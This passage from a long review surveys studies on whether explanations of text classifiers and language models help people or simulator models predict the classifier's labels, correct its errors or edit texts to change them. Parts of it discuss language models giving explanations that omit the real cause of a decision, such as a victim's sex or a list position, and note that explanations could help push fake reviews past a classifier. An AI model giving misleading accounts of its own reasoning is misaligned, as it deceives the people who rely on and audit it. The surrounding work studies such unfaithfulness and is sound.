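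These are the results for the more complex classifier, a version of BERT, in percent.

| Explanation during training | Labels guessed correctly | Labels changed in training | Labels changed in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Word weights from a simple model | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| The same weights and a list of cue words | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

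None of the explanations significantly affected how well participants guessed the label. But participants who had seen the cue words changed the label of 31.6% of the test reviews by editing them, compared with 12.4% for those who had seen no explanation. To find these words, the researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT's labels on 13,700 other hotel reviews, then listed the 20 words that counted most towards each label. About one in five edits used these words, even in the test, when the list was no longer on the screen.

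The list describes how the classifier behaves in general, not why it made any one decision, and it helped people more than highlights based on the review in front of them. Even exact explanations of single decisions had little lasting effect. The other classifier was linear, so its word weights showed precisely how it reached each label. Participants changed 36.7% of the labels when they could see these weights and 8.2% when they couldn't. After the weights were removed, the corresponding figures were 16.0% and 15.0%.

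A person who wants to change the label on their own review can see the explanation while editing, so the training results may be the better guide for them. In training, integrated gradients helped significantly and LIME didn't. Someone trying to get a fake review past the classifier could use the same help.

### Deciding with the classifier's help

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used the same kind of hotel reviews but asked crowdworkers to decide whether each review was genuine, rather than predict what the classifier would call it. Each group had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each.

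| Help given | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1 |
| Classifier's label | 61.9 |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7 |
| Label and shaded words | 72.5 |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6 |

Highlighting or shading words without showing the label helped only slightly. Some of that help may have come from the three examples at the start. One participant noticed that the deceptive example used "my" and "I" a lot and tried to match that pattern.

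Adding shaded words to the label raised participants' accuracy by 10.6 points, but the shading seems to have helped mostly by getting them to follow the classifier more often. There is little sign that it helped them spot the classifier's mistakes. Participants who saw both the label and the shading agreed with the classifier 78.7% of the time, and the classifier was right 87% of the time. If they had agreed that often at random, whether or not the classifier was right, their accuracy would have been 0.787 × 87% + 0.213 × 13%, or about 71%. They scored 72.5%, compared with the 87% they would have scored by accepting every label.

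People also agreed with the classifier more when they had no good reason to. Shading random words significantly increased agreement, though less than the real shading did. Telling people that the classifier was 50% accurate also increased agreement, compared with giving no accuracy statement. This effect largely disappeared when people were also told that 50% meant being correct 5 out of 10 times.

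Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, chose Wikipedia comments that their classifier often got wrong, so that participants couldn't succeed by agreeing with it more. In their view, an explanation is useful only if it lets people overrule the classifier's mistakes more often than they reject its correct answers.

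Fifty-four people rated each comment. Another 480 crowdworkers then predicted what share of the 54 had called it toxic, choosing among four ranges: up to a quarter, a quarter to half, half to three quarters, or more than three quarters. The classifier chose the right range for only 37.5% of the comments.

| Help given | Correct (%) | Toxicity underestimated (%) | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
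| None | 54.4 | 27.6 | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4 | 35.3 | 9.8 |
| Classifier's prediction | 52.5 | 31.5 | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4 | 33.7 | 10.0 |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of five points, so a large benefit is unlikely. But highlights changed the kind of mistakes people made. When participants weren't shown the classifier's prediction, those who saw highlights underestimated toxicity more often and overestimated it less often than those who had no help. Carton and colleagues suggest that people focused on the highlighted words and paid less attention to the rest of the text, which sometimes contained abuse too. When the classifier predicted low toxicity, it usually highlighted little or nothing, and participants were less inclined to question the lack of highlighted evidence.

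Highlights saved time when people also saw the prediction, but marking words from a list of toxic terms worked about as well as the more sophisticated method.

A short written explanation can spell out the prejudice that a post implies, which a highlight can't. In *BiasX* (2023), a study with over 450 participants, such explanations helped people acting as moderators recognise subtly toxic posts. They could also be unhelpful or even harmful when the model that wrote them missed the implied prejudice. These explanations describe the post more than the classifier, so a moderator can make better decisions without learning anything about how the classifier works.

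Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to write explanations that improve decisions. Participants read a short social media post and decided whether a person or an AI had written it. Below each post, they saw a list of things to look for, such as informal phrases or neatly balanced emotions, but no verdict. With lists from three commercial language models, 2,452 volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

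The researchers used these volunteers' 21,263 decisions to train a program that predicts how people will respond to a post and its hints. They then trained the language model Qwen 3.6 to write hints that the program predicted would lead people to the right answer. In a new experiment with 693 participants, they compared these hints with hints from three other versions of Qwen.

| What the model learned to write | Correct decisions (%) |
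|---|---|
| Hints predicted to help people decide | 63.7 |
| Hints predicted to help a language model decide | 55.1 |
| Hints followed by its own correct verdict | 54.6 |
| Hints that a language model prefers | 51.0 |

The version that learned to give correct verdicts could identify the author of 85.7% of posts by itself, but people who read its hints were right only 54.6% of the time. Readers did not get much of the information that the model could use. Training on people's actual decisions helped considerably, but every group in the experiment saw hints, so the results don't show how much better people did with hints than they would have without them.

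The better hints may also have revealed the answer. A hint to look for awkward grammar suggests a human author without naming one. In the first set of decisions, people recognised AI-written posts 65.3% of the time when the hints contained terms associated with AI, and 37.3% of the time when they contained terms associated with people. Participants may have been choosing the author the hints suggested, much as Lai and Tan's participants followed the label.

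### Why are the gains on text small?

People can read the text for themselves, so highlighting "what a waste of time" adds little. Balancing the test cases keeps their own reading from raising their scores, but it doesn't stop them from relying on it. Treviso and Martins' readers had only word clouds as evidence about a film review, which helps to explain why they did so well.

But this can't be the whole reason. Hardly anyone can tell a fake hotel review from a genuine one, and explanations still didn't help participants in Arora and colleagues' study guess the classifier's labels.

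Another difficulty is that reviews have few words in common. A table of income data has the same columns for everyone, so what people learn about the effect of education in one case can help with the next, but someone who learns that "bittersweet" mattered in one film review may never see the word again. This may be why LIME helped with income but not with film reviews, and why a general list of cue words helped people edit hotel reviews when LIME's highlights didn't.

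Participants also had little practice. Hase and Bansal gave them 16 examples and Arora and colleagues gave them 20, whereas the programs that learned from explanations in other studies had hundreds or thousands. Predicting a label requires knowing how all the words in a text combine. Arora and colleagues argue that editing is easier because a person can succeed after learning a few of the classifier's associations.

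Highlights can also help with the wrong part of the task. Carton and colleagues suspect that their participants easily found the offensive words but struggled to judge how other people would react to them, which highlighting the words didn't help them do.

Carton and colleagues expect the most room for improving decisions when the person and the classifier are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people without help were right 51% of the time and the classifier 87%, so a person's judgement could improve on the classifier's in only a few cases.

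### Feeling that one understands

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For film reviews, LIME got the highest average rating, 4.78, although it barely improved predictions. The ratings didn't reliably predict which explanations would help. In the counterfactual test on film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. A weak connection is still possible, but asking people whether an explanation is good doesn't seem to be a substitute for testing whether it helps them predict what the system will do.

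Shu and colleagues cite two similar findings by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. In one study, how much people trusted explanations and which ones they preferred didn't predict how well they made decisions. In the other, the design that helped people most got the worst ratings.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, measured only what participants felt. They showed 128 people seven graphics that explained AI models' output, once alone and once with a text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol on how to read them. One graphic highlighted words in a biography from which a classifier had predicted the person's job.

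Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I understand how the model works" on a five-point scale. The added text raised the average rating for understanding from 3.61 to 3.96, a gain of 0.35 points, and for trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. The highlighted biography had the smallest gain in understanding, 0.19 points, and its gain in trust wasn't statistically significant. Participants felt they understood this graphic best even without the text. But the differences between the seven gains could be due to chance, and one example can't represent all text classifiers.

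The participants weren't typical laypeople, since 59% said they used tools for explaining AI at least weekly. Those who used such tools less often gained more from the text.

The study did not test whether participants understood what they were shown. In a statistical analysis, almost all of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in participants' feeling of understanding. Truss and colleagues point out that the text may really have helped people understand the graphics, or a logical-sounding explanation may have created an illusion of understanding that made the predictions seem more credible.

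The texts give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. The researchers had instructed the language model to present the graphics as support for human decisions and to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. In its text about a circuit board, for example, participants read that such graphics had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain how the model behind the graphics works. Lai and Tan had already found that people follow a classifier more readily when they are told its accuracy, even if the stated accuracy is no better than a coin toss.

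## What changes when a language model explains its own decision in sentences?

Anyone can now use a general-purpose language model as a text classifier, for example by pasting in a film review and asking whether it is positive or negative. The same model can then write out its reasons in ordinary English. An explanation such as "The review is negative because its author regrets the time spent on the film" is much easier to understand than a list of scored words.

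Nothing guarantees that a language model's explanation reflects how it made the decision. A gradient or erasure explainer calculates its scores from the classifier's workings. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, and it learned to do so from people's explanations of their own decisions. It can therefore give a sensible reason for a label that it chose on other grounds.

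A language model that explains its own decision can either choose a label and then justify it (a post-hoc explanation) or write out its reasoning step by step and then choose the label (a chain of thought). A chain of thought sounds more trustworthy because the label comes after the reasoning and could depend on it.

### Predicting other answers from the stated reason

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply counterfactual simulation to free-text explanations. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and can check whether it does.

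In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. The explanation was coherent and its background facts were correct, but it gave the reader a false idea of how GPT-4 answers such questions.

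The full test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write related questions that the explanation seems to settle. The researchers used GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, the same two models whose explanations they were testing.
3. People read the explanation and infer the model's answer to each related question, or decide that no answer follows.
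4. The model answers the related questions itself.

Precision is the share of the inferred answers that match the model's actual answers. Suppose we test the explanation of our film review's label on ten other reviews. The reader can infer a label for eight of them, and the model gives six of those eight the inferred label. The precision is 6/8, or 75%, because the two reviews for which the reader couldn't infer a label are excluded. Chen and colleagues also measured generality, which is how much the related questions differ from one another, since an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question is of little use.

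Readers could draw on common knowledge, but they had to accept whatever the explanation stated. If a model wrote that omnivores can use chopsticks, readers were supposed to infer that it would answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can use them.

On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. A reader who relied on the explanations would therefore be wrong about one time in five, compared with half the time by guessing. Chains of thought did no better than post-hoc explanations. Precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers had the models generate explanations for the answer they had not chosen, so the measure can at least detect bad explanations.

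People also rated how plausible the explanations were, and their ratings had almost no connection with precision (a correlation of 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the raters agreed moderately well with one another. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations better guides to what the models will do.

In their study, nobody made predictions without the explanations. A reader who assumed that GPT-4 answers easy questions correctly might have done nearly as well, so a precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

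### How much does the explanation add?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, included the missing comparison. They turned each row of seven data tables into a short text. One text describes a man in his forties with chest pain and normal cholesterol, and the model has to predict whether he has heart disease. For other texts, it predicts whether an employee will soon leave or whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model chooses between two labels each time, so this is text classification, although the texts are filled-in templates and not anyone's own writing.

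The researchers paired each text with a similar one from the same table, usually differing in no more than two details, which gave 7,000 pairs. They tested 18 language models, from very small ones to leading commercial models of late 2025. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, served as predictors. For each pair, a predictor saw both texts and the tested model's label for the first, then predicted that model's label for the second, once without the model's explanation of the first label and once with it. The researchers averaged the results across the five predictors.

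The Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) compares the improvement with the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The predictors were wrong 30% of the time at first, and the explanations removed three tenths of those errors. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative NSG means they lowered accuracy. Dividing by the possible improvement gives more credit for gains made when accuracy is already high. A rise from 0.90 to 0.96 is smaller than a rise from 0.70 to 0.79, but it removes 60% of the errors.

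Here are the results for five of the 18 models, in percent.

| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 |

Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains between 11% and 37%. The smallest models gave the worst explanations, but beyond a modest size, bigger models had no clear advantage. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored highest.

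Even after dividing by the possible improvement, a recipient who can already guess what a model will do gains less from its explanations. The weakest of the five predictors improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. The strongest improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. The NSG was 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. One model, Gemma 3 12B, scored −30% on these dilemmas, so the predictors would have done better without its explanations.

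In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the men and the women. Under that principle, the car should still have continued straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The choice seems to have depended on the victims' sex, which was not mentioned in the explanation.

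Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The count includes cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway, so some of these explanations may have been unhelpful rather than harmful. The traffic dilemma isn't typical. When models predicted income, changes to a person's sex, race or age didn't make misleading explanations more common, but changes to education or occupation did. The researchers think misleading explanations mostly reflect the difficulty of putting complicated judgements into words, not an attempt to hide prejudice.

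### Would another model's explanation do as well?

An explanation might help for reasons that have little to do with the model that wrote it. It might supply useful background, such as which symptoms suggest heart disease. It might also reduce a bias in the predictors, which too often expected the label to change between the two texts when they had no explanation. One predictor wrongly expected a change in 35% of the cases where the label stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 18%.

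To separate these effects from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model that had chosen the same label but came from a different family (a series of related models, such as GPT-5). The table shows the NSG for each family in percent.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
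| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped predictors more than a substitute did, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee with a low salary and little education would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on the short time in the job, while Claude's cited a combination of salary, rank, age and education. When the researchers increased the employee's education and time in the job, the two models chose different labels. All five predictors got the model's new label right after reading its own explanation, and all five got it wrong after reading the other model's.

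Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some access to their own decision-making that outsiders lack. But in the table, the outsiders' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. The outsiders had only the text and the label, so any capable model could have worked out most of the information that helped the predictors.

Even the small advantage may not appear in other tests. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model learned from examples of its own behaviour and, in a separate run, from examples of the other's. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same examples. This test used yes-or-no predictions instead of written explanations, so it doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues' result,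 but it doesn't support the idea of special self-knowledge.

### Do people predict better too?

In Mayne and colleagues' study, only language models received the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also tested people. GPT-4 answered 50 yes-or-no general-knowledge questions and explained its answers. For each question, language models wrote three follow-up questions, and the researchers made four more by changing the original in ways based on Grice's maxims, such as adding a relevant fact or replacing a key word with a near-synonym. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-up questions, with and without its explanations, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

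| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Questions with an added fact | 76% | 82% |
| Questions written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The study's summary reports that explanations consistently improved accuracy for both people and models. But people made only one more correct prediction in every 50, which could be due to chance, and their confidence rose far more than their accuracy. Reading a model's reasons may therefore make someone surer of what it will do next without making them much better at predicting it.

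Language models in the same role appeared to benefit much more than the volunteers did. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. Some of this gain may come from the models answering more often. Before it saw explanations, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of yes-or-no question, which is below chance, apparently because, unlike the volunteers, it could decline to guess.

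These models also tended to predict that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer, and explanations reduced this bias. When the first answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up question, explanations made the models predict that answer again 20 to 30 percentage points less often.

The volunteers' comments show when an explanation helps. One explanation mentioned a US programme that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils. The same rule applied to the next question, and a volunteer used it to predict GPT-4's answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. The researchers describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic, because they sound relevant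 but the detail that catches the reader's attention didn't determine the answer.

### Word scores turned into sentences

A program can also turn an attribution into a sentence that doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares such sentences with reasons that models wrote themselves, on questions about short passages. An attribution method altered parts of each passage to find the one that most affected the model's answer, and a program inserted that part into a sentence template.

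When the question was who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, one version of the explanation gave "Arthur" as the most important word. Another quoted the whole sentence from the passage about the British engineer Arthur Woolf and his patent. In a third, a language model reworded the evidence to make it more fluent.

The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the predictor's share of exactly correct predictions on 1,204 further questions. The predictor was again a language model.

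| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Evidence reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's reason, written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's reasoning, written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Single-word explanations were useless, and fluent wording helped little. Quoted sentences worked much better than the reasons the models gave after deciding, and only chains of thought worked better than quoted sentences.

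However, the predictor never saw the passage, so an explanation that quotes it gives the predictor facts it needs to answer the next question. In one case, a model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The next question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the predictor correctly predicted that the model would reply that the passage didn't give an answer. The reasoning had given the predictor information about the passage but little about how the model reads passages. These extra facts can't account for the whole gain from quoted sentences, because a sentence picked at random added only 4.5 points for Llama. But they make the figures a poor guide to how much a better-informed reader would gain.

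The author of our film review already has the text and would gain nothing from seeing it quoted. In studies where the predictor didn't depend on the explanation for the text, chains of thought had no such advantage. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two forms, and neither did the study with the 28 volunteers. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations models wrote for users, which averaged 135 words, helped predictors more than the reasoning behind them, which averaged 722. They suggest that the useful parts are harder to find in the longer text. The short explanation is probably better for a layperson, as well as more convenient.

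### Faithful, or only useful?

Mayne and colleagues regard their gain as a measure of faithfulness, because someone who has read a true account of a model's reasons should be better at predicting its answers in similar cases. Others claim less for this kind of test. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes it as shifting attention from internal faithfulness to practical usefulness, and the study with the volunteers explicitly doesn't claim that GPT-4's explanations were faithful.

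The principle works better for exposing false explanations than for confirming true ones. If GPT-5.2 had been following a rule against taking active measures, it would have followed the rule after the men and women changed places. It didn't, and that one failed prediction casts serious doubt on the stated reason. But a successful prediction doesn't establish that the stated reason was the real one, because explanations by outsiders with no access to the model's workings led to nearly as many successes. The margin by which a model's own explanation outperforms an outsider's is better evidence of faithfulness, and in Mayne and colleagues' study it was only 2 to 4 points of NSG.

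Some recipients may still need only a useful explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which adopts the usefulness view, gives the example of a model that says, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'." If this explanation is accurate, a reader can predict every refusal without knowing anything about the model's internal calculations. A film reviewer who learned an equally accurate rule about wasted time would know what to edit.

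Most explanations are incomplete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model's reasoning can contain enough detail for an observer to reproduce its prediction and still omit a hint that influenced it. The paper argues that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list every influence. This is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't help a person if the omitted influence decided their case.

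An average can hide such an omission. Suppose a lender's model explains its decisions in terms of income and debt, but the applicant's sex changes the decision in 20 of 1,000 test pairs. The predictors get those 20 wrong, yet their overall accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, so the NSG is 0.30. If the explanations had revealed the influence of sex and the predictors had got all 20 right, accuracy would have been 0.81 and the NSG about 0.37. Nobody could tell from a score of 0.30 that the explanations were concealing discrimination. An auditor would have to examine the pairs in which only the applicant's sex differs.

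Researchers have also tried to improve models' explanations of themselves by rewarding predictive gain. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answers. They planted hints in some questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. After training, the second model scored 35 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, at detecting whether a hint had changed the answer. Its accuracy on ordinary related questions rose by only 2 points. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on detailed, tested explanations of the models' own behaviour. The explanations these models then wrote helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

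Karvonen and colleagues also studied explanations from models without this training. They collected unexpected behaviour and mistakes from realistic conversations, then edited the prompts to find the causes. None of their five predictors did better with the models' explanations than without them. In one example, a model had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

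They suggest that their result differs from Mayne and colleagues' because the kind of task was different. When a model assesses a patient for heart disease, the reasons anyone would expect are often the ones that matter, so a conventional explanation predicts its behaviour fairly well. When a model does something odd, the conventional explanation is more likely to be wrong. People usually ask for an explanation when a decision surprises them, so the model's own account may be least reliable when a layperson most wants one.

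## Can a language model stand in for the layperson?

In most tests of written explanations, a language model reads the explanation and predicts what the explained model will do next. Programs have stood in for the layperson since Treviso and Martins' experiments in 2020, but theirs was a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word and is clearly unlike a human reader. A language model can follow the same instructions as a volunteer, read the same explanation and reply in English, which makes it easy to treat its score as a person's.

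### Why replace people?

The most obvious reason to use a language model in place of laypeople is that it costs less. Hase and Bansal collected about 2,100 responses from 32 undergraduates, which was too few to tell most explanations apart. *ConSim* reports more than 23,000 experiments on the language model GPT-4o mini for about $7. Each experiment asked for 20 predictions, or over 460,000 in total.

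Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, add that specialists such as doctors have little time for experiments, and that studies with few participants can give inconsistent results. Anyone can rerun a test on a language model as often as they like. *Evaluating Explanations* also mentions that people's preconceptions may stop them from imitating a classifier accurately. This is a doubtful argument for using a language model, because real laypeople have preconceptions too, and a good explanation has to work in spite of them.

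### How ConSim works

ConSim tests explanations made of concepts, which are patterns in the classifier's internal numbers. A program finds these patterns by analysing many texts, then labels each one with the words that activate it most. One classifier in the study guesses people's jobs from short biographies, and one of its concepts was labelled "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel". The explanation shows how strongly each concept counts for or against a job, on a four-sign scale from "−−" to "++".

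Each experiment has three phases:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and a list of the possible labels. In some versions it also sees the main concepts for each label.
2. It reads 20 texts with the labels that the classifier gave them. Some versions add the concepts that counted in each decision, and some leave this phase out.
3. It reads 20 new texts, without explanations, and predicts the classifier's label for each.

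The score is the share of correct predictions in the third phase. The researchers compare it with the same simulator's score without explanations. They choose the 40 texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them, a precaution Hase and Bansal also took.

That precaution isn't enough by itself, because a language model can recognise a surgeon's biography and may answer "surgeon" without knowing anything about the classifier. In half of the versions, the researchers therefore replaced the label names, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". The simulator then has to work out from the examples and explanations which biographies the classifier puts in Class_0.

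Explanations made no detectable difference when the real names were shown, and the researchers suspected that GPT-4o mini was taking a shortcut and ignoring the concepts. Explanations clearly helped once the names were hidden. The study ranked five methods of finding concepts, two of which did worse overall than no explanation. Two versions of Google's Gemini produced similar rankings, but the researchers acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the methods the same way.

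### High scores without an explanation

In September 2026, some of the same researchers re-examined the method in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used four fairly small language models as simulators and six text collections. Besides concepts, they tested written reasons and word scores from LIME.

In the barest version, the simulator got only the task description and the real names of the labels. It saw no examples of the classifier's decisions and no explanations, yet it scored above 0.7 on several collections. A simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5, since the classifier was wrong half the time. To reach 0.7, it must also have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

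0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

A simulator can predict a classifier's mistakes without any knowledge of the classifier if both tend to misclassify the same texts. For example, a classifier might wrongly choose "dentist" for a biography of a surgeon who operates on jaws and teaches at a dental school. A language model reading the same biography might make the same mistake, and its answer would count as a successful prediction.

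Shared mistakes are less likely with film reviews, because their sentiment is usually clear. In the most basic version, all four simulators gave the true sentiment for more than 90% of the reviews, but across all the versions they matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time. If the classifier had wrongly called our film review positive, a simulator would read "what a waste of time" and answer "negative", whatever the examples and explanations had shown about how the classifier behaves.

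Explanations changed few of the simulators' predictions. On average, the simulators gave the same answer in any two versions of the test 77% to 90% of the time. For three of the simulators, concept explanations typically raised the score by only one to three points out of 100, and written reasons did not reliably raise it. The fourth, Llama, scored lower with every kind of explanation than with none.

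The content of the explanations seemed to make little difference to the simulator's score. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's main concept for "dentist" was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified", which counted in favour of the label. Another method's main concept was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", which counted against it. A person would probably find the first far more helpful, but the simulator's average score was 0.712 with either method.

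These results could mean that the explanations contain little that helps anyone predict the classifier, or that the simulators fail to use what they contain. The researchers favour the second interpretation because three different kinds of explanation all had small effects, but they say their evidence doesn't prove it. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even when the simulator disagreed generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most clearly with labels that are hard to tell apart, such as "anger", "annoyance" and "neutral", where the simulator couldn't rely as much on its own judgement.

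### Hiding the names creates another shortcut

To test the version with hidden names, the researchers made a deliberately worthless explanation whose concepts are the labels themselves. When the names are visible, it shows the simulator, for example, that the concept "surgeon" counts towards the label "surgeon". On average, this explanation scored 0.002 higher than no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

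When the names are hidden, the same explanation shows that "surgeon" counts towards Class_0. This reveals what Class_0 means, so the simulator can go back to classifying biographies by itself. This explanation scored higher than every genuine concept method, by at least 0.022, and 0.138 higher than giving no explanation. The 0.138 gap is large partly because a third of the comparisons included no examples, so a simulator without an explanation could only guess which class was which.

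The film review would work the same way. If the labels are Class_0 and Class_1, an explanation that links Class_0 to "negative" is enough for a language model to label every review. The model would learn which label goes with which sentiment, but not why the classifier made its decisions.

Taking explanations away before the test doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because a simulator that has learned what Class_0 means can use that knowledge on every later text. Removing the label's name from the explanation wouldn't prevent it either, since "scalpel" would identify the surgeons nearly as well. The genuine concept "attorneys, lawyer, counsel" also reveals the name of its class, so some of the benefit that ConSim found with hidden names may have come from decoding the labels.

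### Making the test harder to cheat

The 2026 study recommends including more of the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier were wrong about 80% of the test texts, a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.2. One that also shared 40% of the mistakes would score 0.52, instead of the 0.7 it would score with an even split of mistakes and correct answers. This works for tasks with several labels, but when there are only two, every mistake is the opposite of the true label, so a simulator could score 0.8 by working out the true label and always giving the opposite. An even split is therefore safer for classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

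Another recommendation is to include, for comparison, an explanation that only names the label. If a genuine explanation doesn't score higher than this one, even a high score is no evidence that it describes the classifier well. Researchers should also choose new or difficult tasks, repeat the test on enough samples of texts, and report the size of the differences as well as their statistical significance.

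Finally, the study advises using several simulators, preferring capable ones, and reporting each one's results separately, which would reveal an exception like Llama. The other three simulators gave the same answer about 85% of the time, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they can all take the same shortcut.

None of the four simulators had more than about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and none reasoned step by step before answering. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable and might make better use of explanations. They are also better at classifying texts, which makes it easier for them to predict the classifier's decision without using the explanation.

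### Training the recipient instead

Sun's 2026 thesis uses trained simulators, which Sun calls agent models, to compare SHAP, attention and integrated gradients, as described earlier. Each agent is a network of the same design as the classifier and still receives explanations during the test.

Explanations that linked pairs of related phrases were the most helpful in 9 of 12 comparisons, and raised the agent's score by up to 7.9 points out of 100. The agent has no general knowledge of the label names beyond what its pre-training supplied, and training rewards it for using the explanations if they help, so it is less likely than an untrained simulator to ignore them. But the agent trains on many more examples than the 16 or 32 that Hase and Bansal's participants had, and a network built like the classifier may use clues that a person wouldn't notice.

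The thesis nevertheless describes such agents as a reliable substitute for people and states that their scores correlate "strongly with human studies". The only source it cites for this is *Evaluating Explanations*, which reports no such correlation. The paper does report a correlation of −0.72 between a student program's score and how many human-made highlights the researchers had removed. This shows that a program learns less when highlights are removed, but nobody tested whether other people learned from the highlights.

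When Pruthi and colleagues tested people, the explanations that had helped programs most gave crowdworkers no detectable advantage over random highlights. Their test also withheld explanations at the end, whereas Sun's agents could still see them, so even a strong correlation would have concerned a different test. *Evaluating Explanations* advises researchers to check explanations with their intended users wherever possible. Sun's thesis calls for further studies with people to check that its measures reflect how useful explanations are in practice.

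### One direct comparison with people

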